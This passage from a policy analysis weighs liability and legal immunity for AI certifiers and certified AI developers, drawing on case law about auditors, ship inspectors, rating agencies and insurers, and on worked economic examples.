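Anthropic's draft bill would rely on private evaluators with much less supervision. They would need no license and could certify themselves, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock expects such auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits."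 A self-certified evaluator has no license to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit would matter more than for a licensed IVO.

The Illinois and California laws appear to leave auditors' liability to ordinary state law. In California, that means cases such as *Hanberry* and *FNS*. In Illinois, a statute protects licensed accountants from most claims by people who are not their clients. The exceptions are fraud and work that the accountants knew was mainly meant to benefit or influence the person suing. An accounting firm that audits an AI developer might try to rely on that statute, but a specialist AI auditor without an accounting license could not, even if it did the same work.

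### Accountants and the fear of unlimited claims

American courts have long limited the liability of accountants, who, like AI certifiers, vouch for a company to outsiders. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), the accounting firm Touche had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 copies for the importer to show to banks and other creditors. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares lent it money and lost heavily when it collapsed.

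A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for negligence. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim because Ultramares was not Touche's client. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." But he allowed a fraud claim, and said a jury could infer fraud if the auditors' carelessness was gross enough to suggest that they had not believed their own certificate.

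The California Supreme Court gave fuller reasons in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992). Arthur Young had approved the 1982 accounts of Osborne Computer, which showed a small profit when the company had lost about $3 million. Investors bought in shortly before it went bankrupt in 1983, and a jury awarded them about $4.3 million for the auditor's negligence. The court reversed the award, 5 to 2, for three main reasons:

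- The client writes the accounts and the auditor only checks them, so liability to every investor could far exceed the auditor's fault.
- Investors and lenders can protect themselves, for example by paying for their own review or asking the auditor for a contractual promise.
- More liability might raise the price of audits, or make them harder to get, without making them more accurate.

The court still allowed a narrower claim for careless misstatements, but only by people whom the auditor knew its report was meant to influence. Many other states use a similar rule.

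The first and third reasons could apply to an AI certifier. The second does not apply to the pharmacy's patient, who had no practical way to commission a review of the assistant or bargain with its certifier, so the accounting cases are a poor precedent for protecting a certifier from claims by people who were physically hurt.

Existing limits on negligence claims for lost income weaken the argument for a special immunity. If a frontier model's cyberattack shut down thousands of businesses for a week, most of the harm would be lost income, and the rules in cases such as *Bily* would already bar most of those businesses from suing a careless IVO. The immunity would mainly take claims away from people who were injured or whose property was destroyed.

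### Ship inspectors

Classification societies are perhaps the closest commercial parallel to an AI certifier. They inspect ships and certify that the ships meet their standards for hulls and machinery. Shipowners hire them, insurers and cargo owners rely on them, and a single mistake can cause losses far larger than the fee.

A cruise ship struck an underwater rock off western Canada in 1984 and sank, and its owner sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had recently certified the ship, for $264 million. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the federal appeals court in New York took the gap between that sum and the Bureau's $85,000 fee as strong evidence that neither side had meant the Bureau to bear the loss. The owner was responsible for keeping the ship seaworthy and could not treat the certificate as a guarantee. The Bureau was also immune under Bahamian law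 for certificates it had issued on behalf of the Bahamas, where the ship was registered.

That reasoning would help an AI certifier if the pharmacy's developer sued it for missing the dosing fault, because the developer built the assistant and could have tested it. It would help much less if the patient sued, because the patient did not agree to any fee and had no part in building the assistant.

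The British case *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995) did involve an outsider. A cargo ship developed a crack in its hull in 1986 and anchored off Puerto Rico. The society's surveyor first called for permanent repairs in dry dock, but the shipowner did not want the expense, and the surveyor eventually let the ship sail after temporary welding. The welding soon failed, and the ship sank with about $6 million of cargo. Shipping law capped the shipowner's liability, so the cargo owners recovered only about $500,000 from the shipowner and sued the society for the rest.

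The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the cargo owners' claim 4 to 1. Lord Steyn assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that the harm was foreseeable, but he thought a duty of care would be unfair because international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who could buy insurance. He described the classification society as a nonprofit body working for safety at sea, and worried that liability would make societies reluctant to survey the ships that most needed it. Lord Lloyd, dissenting, saw an ordinary case of physical damage caused by a careless expert.

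English courts have not extended *Marc Rich* to injured people. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), a passenger was hurt when a kit-built light aircraft crashed, and the Court of Appeal allowed him to sue the inspector who had certified it as fit to fly. The judges distinguished *Marc Rich* partly because the passenger, unlike a cargo owner, had suffered a personal injury.

Two oil spills show that a recklessness standard can protect certifiers without ruling out their liability. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, Spain sought about $1 billion from the ship's certifier, the American Bureau of Shipping. In 2012, the federal appeals court in New York assumed that a certifier could be liable for recklessness but found too little evidence of it. The same year, France's highest court upheld the liability of the Italian certifier RINA for its reckless conduct in certifying the tanker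 *Erika*, which broke apart off Brittany in 1999.

### Credit rating agencies after 2008

Before the financial crisis, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. When investors sued, the agencies argued that the First Amendment protects ratings as opinions about the future.

The argument worked best when an agency had published the rating to everyone. In 2012, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by five Ohio pension funds that said they had lost $457 million. The agencies did worse in a California case about ratings that went only to a limited group of investors. CalPERS, a pension fund for public employees, had invested $1.3 billion in three funds with top ratings. A state appeals court let its claim for careless misstatement proceed in 2014, and S&P later settled for $125 million and Moody's for $130 million. An Australian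 appeals court went further in 2014, holding S&P liable to town councils that had relied on its top rating of a complex investment and lost most of their money.

Governments recovered much more. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the Justice Department and a group of states, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. Pension funds and governments could afford years of litigation against the rating agencies. A family suing an AI certifier might need a lawyer willing to advance the cost of several experts.

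The best evidence that certifiers might refuse to work comes from the same period. Federal law makes experts liable for misstatements in documents that companies file when selling securities, but a rule exempted rating agencies until Congress repealed it in July 2010. The agencies immediately refused to let companies include their ratings in those documents. Other regulations required the ratings for many asset-backed securities, so part of that market stopped. Within days, the Securities and Exchange Commission told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out. The Commission later extended that permission indefinitely, so the agencies avoided the new liability entirely.

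Accountants, by contrast, still audit public offerings, even though the same securities law has made them liable since 1933 for the accounts they certify, unless they can prove that they made a reasonable investigation. But they had decades to develop auditing standards, and the law limits damages to what investors paid for the securities. The rating agencies could also refuse without losing much business, because they kept selling ratings for other uses, whereas an IVO that refused to assess frontier models would lose its main business.

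### The case for protecting certifiers

Because there are few AI certifiers, their refusal to take on work is a serious possibility. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a system of private assessors for frontier models would have to start from scratch and would serve roughly five developers. Demand is rising quickly. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If two or three qualified groups refused work for fear of lawsuits, a developer might have nobody competent to hire.

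The size of the possible harm also weakens the usual argument for liability. A nonprofit with $20 million would lose everything to a $20 million judgment, so a claim for $2 billion would give it no more reason to be careful. The threat of a larger claim might only persuade its staff to work elsewhere. A wealthy accounting firm might accept the risk, but would probably charge a great deal and might have less technical skill.

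Certifiers that stayed in the market would probably protect themselves. After *Dekens*, an AI certifier has reason to promise as little as possible. Its lawyers might also prefer 3,000 routine questions that any expert witness would recognize to a new test that might find an unfamiliar danger. If a contract required the developer to reimburse the certifier, the certifier would also have a financial interest in the survival of the company it is supposed to judge.

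These arguments are strongest for frontier models and catastrophic harm. Commercial insurance can cover an overdose that costs $4 million, and many organizations could learn to test an AI pharmacy assistant. General immunity for AI certifiers would therefore be hard to justify.

### The case for liability

The threat of a lawsuit gives a certifier a reason to deliver bad news to a developer that usually pays it and may decide whether to hire it again. Concern for its reputation might do the same, but this works badly when disasters are rare. If a careless IVO keeps approving a developer whose models have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about an 82 percent chance that no catastrophe will occur in 20 years. Clients could not then tell the IVO from a careful competitor by its record, and some might prefer it for being quicker.

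Lawsuits also compensate injured people. If a state with a law like Ohio's HB 628 gave certifiers immunity too, someone hurt by a carelessly built and tested system might recover nothing from anyone.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would rely on the regulator instead. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom called for independent verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes." Victims could hardly ever sue these organizations, but the bill would require the government to revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified did not achieve acceptable protection against catastrophe. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make.

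This test is well designed because it rewards the IVO for reporting problems. Unlike a damages claim, it could also apply before anyone was hurt. But a regulator that has licensed only three IVOs may hesitate to close one, since the developers that depend on it would need another assessor. The US Justice Department faced a similar problem with accounting firms. Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it in 2002 over the Enron scandal, which left four large firms. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution, and many observers thought they feared leaving only three.

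The bill would also require a yearly government report on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which could show whether a shortage persists. If the shortage ends, the main reason for the immunity disappears, so Congress could make the immunity expire unless the reports continued to support it. The June draft was simpler, with the whole section on IVOs expiring after three years.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, "with no blanket safe harbor," would attach consequences to the other obligations in a frontier AI law. It also suggests that, while there are so few developers, a government-run system might be faster and more independent than private assessors. That would solve the shortage of assessors without giving private firms immunity, although after *Varig* it might not leave victims much better off.

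### Rules between immunity and full liability

A legislature could make certifiers liable only for gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from reasonable care. A certifier would not be liable for an honest mistake in choosing a scoring method, but it would have a much weaker defense if it asked 300 dosing questions when its standard called for 3,000. This rule would ease certifiers' fear of being second-guessed, but people harmed by ordinary carelessness could not recover damages from the certifier. Juries would also have to decide what counts as an extreme departure in a field that has not yet agreed on normal practice.

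Germany caps what an auditor owes the company it audits. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing, lawmakers raised the cap for audits of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. Under European Union rules on ship inspection, a classification society must reimburse a government that a court holds liable for an accident the society carelessly caused. The government may agree to limit that amount, but to no less than €4 million for deaths and injuries or €2 million for property damage. Neither limit applies if the society was grossly negligent.

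A liability cap based on the certifier's fee is easy to insure, but it doesn't reflect the size of the harm. It also gives a certifier that charges little for a quick check less to lose than one that charges more for a thorough check.

If a certifier owes only its own share of the loss, a bankrupt developer's share goes unpaid. Under US securities law, defendants who did not knowingly break the law normally pay only their own share, but if another defendant can't pay, they may have to pay up to 50% more than that. They must also cover the whole unpaid amount owed to investors of modest means who lost a large part of their savings. An AI law could give similar priority to people with serious physical injuries.

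The hospital attack that killed 60 people shows how much these rules differ in practice. Suppose each family's loss is $4 million, or $240 million in total. The developer is bankrupt, and a jury assigns the certifier 20 percent of the blame for ordinary carelessness. The certifier earned $2 million for its assessment and has $50 million in insurance but few other assets.

| Rule | What the certifier owes | What each family would probably receive |
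|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act immunity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Liability only for gross negligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cap of five times the fee | $10 million | About $167,000 |
| Its own share only | $48 million | $800,000 |
| Its own share plus half as much again | $72 million | About $833,000 |
| The whole loss | $240 million | About $833,000 |

The last three rules produce almost the same payments because the certifier's insurance runs out. If the certifier had only $5 million of insurance, each family would receive about $83,000 under any of the last four rules. Requiring certifiers to carry substantial insurance would therefore matter more to victims of a disaster than the choice between a proportionate share and full liability.

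Insurance matters less for the certifier's incentives than one might expect, because the developer also has something to lose. Suppose another round of tests would cost $500,000 and reduce the chance of the attack by 1 in 200. The tests would be worth doing because they would prevent an expected loss of $1.2 million. A certifier responsible for 20 percent of the loss would save only $240,000 and might skip them. A solvent developer responsible for the other 80 percent would save $960,000 and so would have reason to pay for them. If the law also protected the developer, neither company would have enough at stake. Limits on a certifier's liability are therefore safer where the developer remains fully liable.

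### Insurers that certify what they insure

Another approach is to have an organization that will pay for accidents do the certifying. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has done this since 1866, when boiler explosions were a common danger in American industry. It inspected boilers and insured them, so a careless inspection could cost it money without any victim having to prove negligence.

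The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched in 2025, applies the idea to AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers subjects such as security, safety, reliability and privacy. Outside auditors check a company's agent against the standard, and the agent must pass further technical tests during the year to keep its certificate. A company that passes can buy insurance against losses the agent causes. AIUC advertised coverage of up to $50 million in its first year.

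Such a scheme would benefit the pharmacy's patient because the developer could pay more than its own assets allowed. It would also give the insurer a reason to check whether the developer had rerun the 3,000 dosing questions on version 4.1, and to raise the price or refuse to renew the policy if it hadn't. Because an insurer sees claims from many companies, it can learn that agents often confuse weekly and daily doses before any single developer does.

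This works only if whoever sets the pass mark bears much of the loss. Startups that design insurance often place the policies with larger insurers, which pay most of the claims. The startup then earns more by selling more policies, at least until those insurers notice the losses. A separate auditor has even less to lose unless the insurer can recover from it for a careless audit.

The policy limit also caps an insurer's incentive to prevent accidents. An insurer with a $50 million limit has the same reason to prevent a $50 million accident as a $5 billion one. Insurers may also refuse to cover accidents that could hit many customers at once. In 2026, an organization that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies.

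A safe harbor could also remove an insurer's incentive to certify carefully. Liability insurance covers only what the developer legally owes. If Ohio enacted HB 628 and licensed an insurer's affiliate as an IVO, the affiliate's certificate would create a presumption against the developer's liability and so reduce what the insurer might have to pay. The insurer would then profit from approving the assistant whether or not it was safe. A state that wanted to combine a safe harbor with certification by insurers would have to require the policy to pay injured people directly, even when the presumption defeats their lawsuit.

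Lawmakers would also have to decide whether victims could sue an AI insurer for a careless inspection. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope Corp.* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court held a contractor's insurer liable to workers hurt when a construction hoist fell, because it had inspected the site carelessly. Illinois and other states then protected such insurers by statute, partly so that they would keep inspecting. Injured workers could still collect workers' compensation without proving fault. Giving AI insurers the same protection would be easier to defend if people hurt by certified systems could also collect compensation without proving fault.

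## Would legal protection for certified developers make AI safer?

Legal protection would probably make some AI developers more careful and others less careful. The effect depends largely on how large a claim the developer could pay, how demanding the certificate is, and who chooses the certifier. No American legislature has yet barred injury claims against certified AI developers, so the evidence comes from economic models and other industries.

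### The case for protection

Most of the proposals make certification voluntary, so developers need a reason to seek it. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* treats a certificate as a sign that a developer has met a heightened standard of care. It suggests that a state could attract more developers by adding protection from injury claims. The public would gain if developers then accepted stricter checks before an accident than a court would have demanded afterward. But Fathom treats the protection as optional and expects certified companies to win customers from their competitors. If that advantage is enough to make developers seek certification, the state doesn't need to limit victims' claims to encourage it.

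Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, made the fullest argument for protection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He doubts that lawsuits are a good way to govern frontier developers. Judges and juries without technical training would write the first standards, in whatever order cases reached them. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal vaccine program. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. If a careless startup built an agent on Anthropic's model and the agent harmed someone, Anthropic would be the natural target even if it had contributed little.

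Ball worries most about claims over misuse. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI models are a similar kind of basic technology. Because people use intelligence in almost everything they do, almost any crime might count as a foreseeable misuse of an AI model.

He would therefore protect certified developers only from claims over other people's misuse of their models. A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model. This would not protect the pharmacy's developer, because a patient who asks how to take methotrexate is not misusing the assistant. Ohio's HB 628 would protect that developer in most cases.

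Ball also draws on history in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, recounting how American judges expanded product liability in the mid-20th century, hoping that manufacturers and insurers would compete to make products safer. By the early 1980s, malpractice premiums were rising 30 percent a year, and some towns could not buy insurance. He calls the expansion a failure but concedes that nobody can say how many lives it saved, so the history is better evidence of the expansion's harms than of whether they outweighed its benefits.

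Another argument for using private certifiers is that government agencies know less about AI than the companies they would regulate, and they write rules slowly. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets" instead. The government would set the outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do, and several licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways of testing for it. In an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which Hadfield wrote with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, these regulators compete on price and convenience but not on how much safety they deliver, because any that miss the government's target lose their license.

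Hadfield's plan does not depend on protecting developers from lawsuits, because it would instead penalize companies that failed to hire a licensed regulator. There can therefore be a good case for competing private certifiers even without a good case for immunity.

### The case against protection

California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) staff raised the main objection in their analysis of the first version of SB 813. They wrote that a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certifier required. They saw the bill as setting a maximum for AI safety, whereas SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have set a minimum. They also expected certifiers competing for clients to lower their standards. A group of consumer and technology organizations suggested simply requiring safety measures by law, as lawmakers do for other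 dangerous products.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argues that a system of approvals gives a company few reasons to keep investing in safety after it gets permission, while liability gives it reasons to do so for as long as the product is in use. He also argues that liability doesn't require legislators to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is, because the amount a company owes grows with the harm that actually occurs.

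Weil adds that liability is most needed when the victim is not the developer's customer. A customer who gets bad answers can switch to another product, though the pharmacy's patient would have needed to know about the fault first. Patients in a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model have no such choice. This is a problem for Ball's narrower plan, which would remove liability for misuse even though misuse often hurts people who aren't customers.

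Some developers have not asked for full protection. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, for example, rejects blanket safe harbors. However, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint does not specify whether following the law would protect a developer or only count as evidence of care.

The AI policy researcher Anton Leicht sees a different flaw. In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch, he notes that legal protection attracts developers only if they fear being sued even after taking reasonable care. A legislature that relied on this fear to encourage certification would have less reason to make its liability law clearer or fairer.

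### A worked example

Supporters and opponents of legal protection both assume that developers respond to financial incentives. They disagree about whether the threat of lawsuits would lead to safer AI than a certifier would require, and a simple example shows that either side can be right.

Suppose that without safeguards, there is a 2 percent chance each year that criminals will use a developer's model to attack hospitals, causing $1 billion in harm. To get a certificate, the developer must spend $4 million a year on filters that block hacking requests, which cuts the chance to 1 percent. It could then spend another $5 million investigating suspicious accounts, which cuts the chance to 0.4 percent. The developer is strictly liable for this harm unless a certificate makes it immune.

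The developer chooses the option with the lowest total cost, counting both its safeguards and the damages it expects to pay. A developer with $300 million can't pay more than that, so it treats the harm as $300 million. The table shows each developer's yearly costs in millions of dollars.

| Developer and rule | No safeguards | Certified safeguards | Both sets | What it buys | Total cost to society |
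|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, liable | 20 | 14 | 13 | Both sets | 13 |
| Can pay in full, immune if certified | 20 | 4 | 9 | Certified set | 14 |
| Has $300 million, liable | 6 | 7 | 10.2 | Nothing | 20 |
| Has $300 million, immune if certified | 6 | 4 | 9 | Certified set | 14 |

The last column adds the cost of safeguards to the full expected harm, whoever bears it. With immunity, the richer developer does only what the certificate requires, and society's cost rises from $13 million to $14 million. The poorer developer, which would otherwise do nothing, now has a reason to get certified, and society's cost falls from $20 million to $14 million.

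The gain is larger than the loss here, but it occurs only among developers with between $200 million and $400 million, who would certify only if that made them immune. A developer with less would not certify even for immunity, because it expects to pay less than $4 million in damages. From $400 million to about $833 million, a developer would buy the certified safeguards under either rule, so immunity would take away victims' compensation without making them safer. Above that, immunity reduces safety. Most frontier developers can pay a $1 billion claim, but many small companies that build on their models cannot.

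Immunity also changes who bears the loss. When the poorer developer is liable, victims' expected losses are $20 million a year, of which they recover $6 million. When it is immune, their expected losses fall to $10 million, but those who are harmed recover nothing. Victims as a group are still better off, because their unrecovered losses fall from $14 million to $10 million.

The effect of legal protection depends on how much the certifier requires. If the certificate required both sets of safeguards, the richer developer would buy them, and society would lose nothing by making it immune from liability. But the poorer developer would have to spend $9 million to avoid $6 million in expected damages, so it would not certify. Any voluntary standard strict enough for the richer developer would therefore be too expensive for the poorer one.

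Legal costs are an argument for immunity. If a lawsuit over the attack cost more than $250 million in lawyers' fees and other expenses, holding the richer developer liable would cost society more than it saved. Ball estimates that about half of the money doesn't reach plaintiffs, which would imply expenses of $500 million, although lawyers usually take a smaller share of very large awards.

Immunity also does less harm when the existing law is weak. Weil notes that courts in negligence cases usually ask narrow questions. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether a lighter car would have been safer. A court might likewise ask whether the AI developer used standard filters and never consider whether it should have investigated suspicious accounts. The richer developer would then stop at the certified safeguards even without immunity. This is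 one reason Weil wants strict liability for frontier models, a position he also took in 2024 in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*.

### Shavell's case for using both

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) why liability alone may not make companies careful enough. In simplified form, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of harm, p(x). If the harm is h, the socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. A liable company instead minimizes x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where y is the most it can pay and q is the chance that its victims will successfully sue. It takes too little care if it cannot pay for the full harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

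A regulator can set a minimum level of care, but Shavell assumes that it does not know how dangerous each company is, so a single standard will be too strict for some companies and too lenient for others. He proposes using regulation and liability together. The regulator sets a somewhat lower standard than it would without liability, which makes companies with few assets take at least that much care. Liability then gives the more dangerous companies a reason to take more care than the standard requires.

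In the example, that would mean requiring the certified safeguards and keeping every developer liable. The richer developer would still buy both sets, at a total cost of $13 million, and the poorer one would have to buy the certified set, at a total cost of $14 million. For each developer, the total cost would be equal to or lower than under the other rules. Offering immunity in return for a voluntary certificate is a different policy, because it replaces liability with regulation for every company that accepts.

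In a companion article, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that meeting a regulation should not generally shield a company from lawsuits, because companies would then do only what the regulation required. Ball cites the same article for another point, that judges can adapt the law as harms occur.

Liability may also do less to make AI safer if victims struggle to prove whose model was used. Suppose victims of the hospital attack had only an even chance of proving that the criminals used this developer's model. The richer developer would expect to pay $500 million instead of $1 billion, so it would buy only the certified safeguards, as it would if it were immune. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff warn in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the victim of malware written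 with AI may never learn that AI was involved.

### What happened when liability changed in other industries

The evidence from medicine supports parts of both arguments. In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) found no sign that vaccines became less safe after Congress moved most injury claims into the federal compensation program. They argue that when the FDA already reviews a product strictly, liability mostly raises its price. This is the best evidence for protecting approved products, but it applies to AI only if certifiers examine models about as thoroughly as the FDA examines vaccines. The FDA can also order changes to a vaccine or withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

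Galasso and Luo (2022) studied the opposite change, a rise in liability risk, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, sold jaw implants containing Teflon, which often broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared implants with other medical devices before and after the lawsuits and found that patents on new implants fell by about a third.

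Something similar could happen to the pharmacy's developer, which may rely on a large company's model. If that company faced large claims over medical advice, it might ban medical uses. The study shows that a supplier with little to gain from a market may leave it, but it measured new inventions, not injuries, so it doesn't show whether patients were worse off.

Moderate liability can encourage research. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared American manufacturing industries and found that liability costs at average levels raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent, and very high costs lowered it. AI developers don't yet know whether their own liability costs are at a level that encourages or discourages research, since few injury claims against them have reached a verdict.

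Other studies show that changing one company's liability affects other people's behavior. In *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (2021), Helland, Lakdawalla, Malani and Seabury compared American states with different rules on drugmakers' liability. When drugmakers faced more liability, doctors faced less and prescribed more drugs. A drugmaker selling in all 50 states had little reason to change its product for any one of them. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok studied a 1994 law that ended most claims against manufacturers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after planes reached that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

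The aircraft result offers limited support for immunity for AI developers. Like the reasoning behind the RISE Act, it could apply to a hospital that can check an AI tool's answers, but not to the pharmacy's patient, and even less to the victims of a cyberattack. The drug study suggests that if a state makes only the developer liable, the pharmacy chain might check the assistant less carefully.

### Who chooses and pays the certifier

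All of the arguments for protection assume that a certificate reflects real safety. The best experiment on this question took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 factories.

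For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many auditors reported figures just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring better people. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the reduction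 came from the dirtiest ones.

This experiment applies well to the certification of ordinary AI products. A second laboratory could rerun the 3,000 dosing questions on the pharmacy assistant and compare the results, much as the engineers repeated the smoke readings. It applies less well to frontier models, because nobody can check an estimate of the chance that a model will help cause a disaster by repeating a measurement, and there are few qualified assessors to choose from at random. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the results don't show whether the choice of auditor, the payment or the repeat measurements mattered most.

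That last uncertainty matters for current auditing arrangements at frontier developers. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI still selected it and approves its individual staff. If letting developers choose their auditors corrupts audits, refusing payment solves only part of the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them.

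Competition among certifiers can make the problem worse, because it makes certifier shopping easier. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the older agencies' ratings went up and became less useful for predicting which companies would default.

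Hadfield answers that a private regulator's market share "drops to zero" if the government finds that it has failed, and that competitors have a reason to expose one another. This should help, but New York's inspection stations were lenient even though they needed a state license and leniency was illegal. The threat works only if the government finds the failures, and Hadfield accepts that her whole plan depends on the government's ability to supervise the private regulators.

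Ball proposes a harsher penalty, under which all of a certifier's clients lose their protection if it loses its license. This would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers known for leniency. In the worked example, suppose a lax certifier let the richer developer spend $1 million on useless safeguards instead of $4 million on real ones. In a year without protection, the developer would buy both sets of safeguards and expect to pay $13 million in all. It would still save money with the lax certifier unless it expected to be without protection more than a quarter of the time.

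If the lax certifier had ten such clients, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 18 percent. If the regulator revoked the certifier's license after each disaster and its clients went a year without protection, they would be unprotected only about 15 percent of the time, which is too little to deter them. Losing protection for two years would raise this to about 27 percent, which is just enough to deter them. A regulator that waits for disasters would therefore need long penalties, but it could act sooner if it repeated certifiers' tests.

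Paying certifiers for each problem they catch also has drawbacks. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of AI companies choosing among private regulators. It warns that companies would adapt to how closely each regulator looked, so regulators would have fewer violations to find and less reason to invest in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators steadily and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught.

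### Harms too large for any developer to pay

No developer could pay in full for the largest AI disasters, so every developer is in the same position as the one with $300 million. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in harm and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is still $20 million a year, but a developer with $10 billion would expect to pay only $2 million of it. That developer would not spend $4 million to halve the risk, or buy a $4 million certificate to escape the $2 million of liability. Protection from lawsuits therefore gives developers little reason to get certified against the harms that frontier certification is supposed to prevent.

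Leicht adds that a possible lawsuit years later may not slow down a company whose leaders believe their next model will transform the world and make them vastly richer. He concludes that some dangers require a government that can step in before a model is released.

Weil's solution is to let people sue over smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger (AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). Suppose a careless release creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of the $100 billion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident with the same cause. The catastrophe's expected harm is $1 million, which no court could collect. But if the minor accident happens, a court could add $100 million in punitive damages. The developer's expected punitive damages would then be $1 million, matching the catastrophe's expected harm, and a court could collect them before any catastrophe happened.

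*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several objections to using punitive damages this way. Courts have never done so, and it might violate the constitutional right to due process. Minor accidents that reliably signal a catastrophe may be hard to identify. Juries would also have to estimate tiny probabilities, so developers would get only a weak, noisy signal about what to fix. The paper suggests that the government insure these risks and charge each developer according to how dangerous its work is.

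A certificate could help set that price, but experience with cyber insurance is discouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers mostly relied on questionnaires to judge companies' security and set premiums by revenue or industry. Companies that improved their security often saved nothing. Insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums. Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because the records might help someone sue.

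The Institute for Law & AI points out that shielding developers from claims would make the prices even less informative, because they would no longer track the risk.

Liability has another limit, even when developers can pay. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges that it makes companies pay for the risks they impose on others but does little to produce public goods. Better methods of testing AI would help every developer and certifier, so no single company has enough reason to pay for them. Schwarcz and Wolff think governments should start by requiring companies to report AI incidents. They note that cyber insurers spent two decades trying to price risks without incident reports, which lawmakers could have required much earlier.
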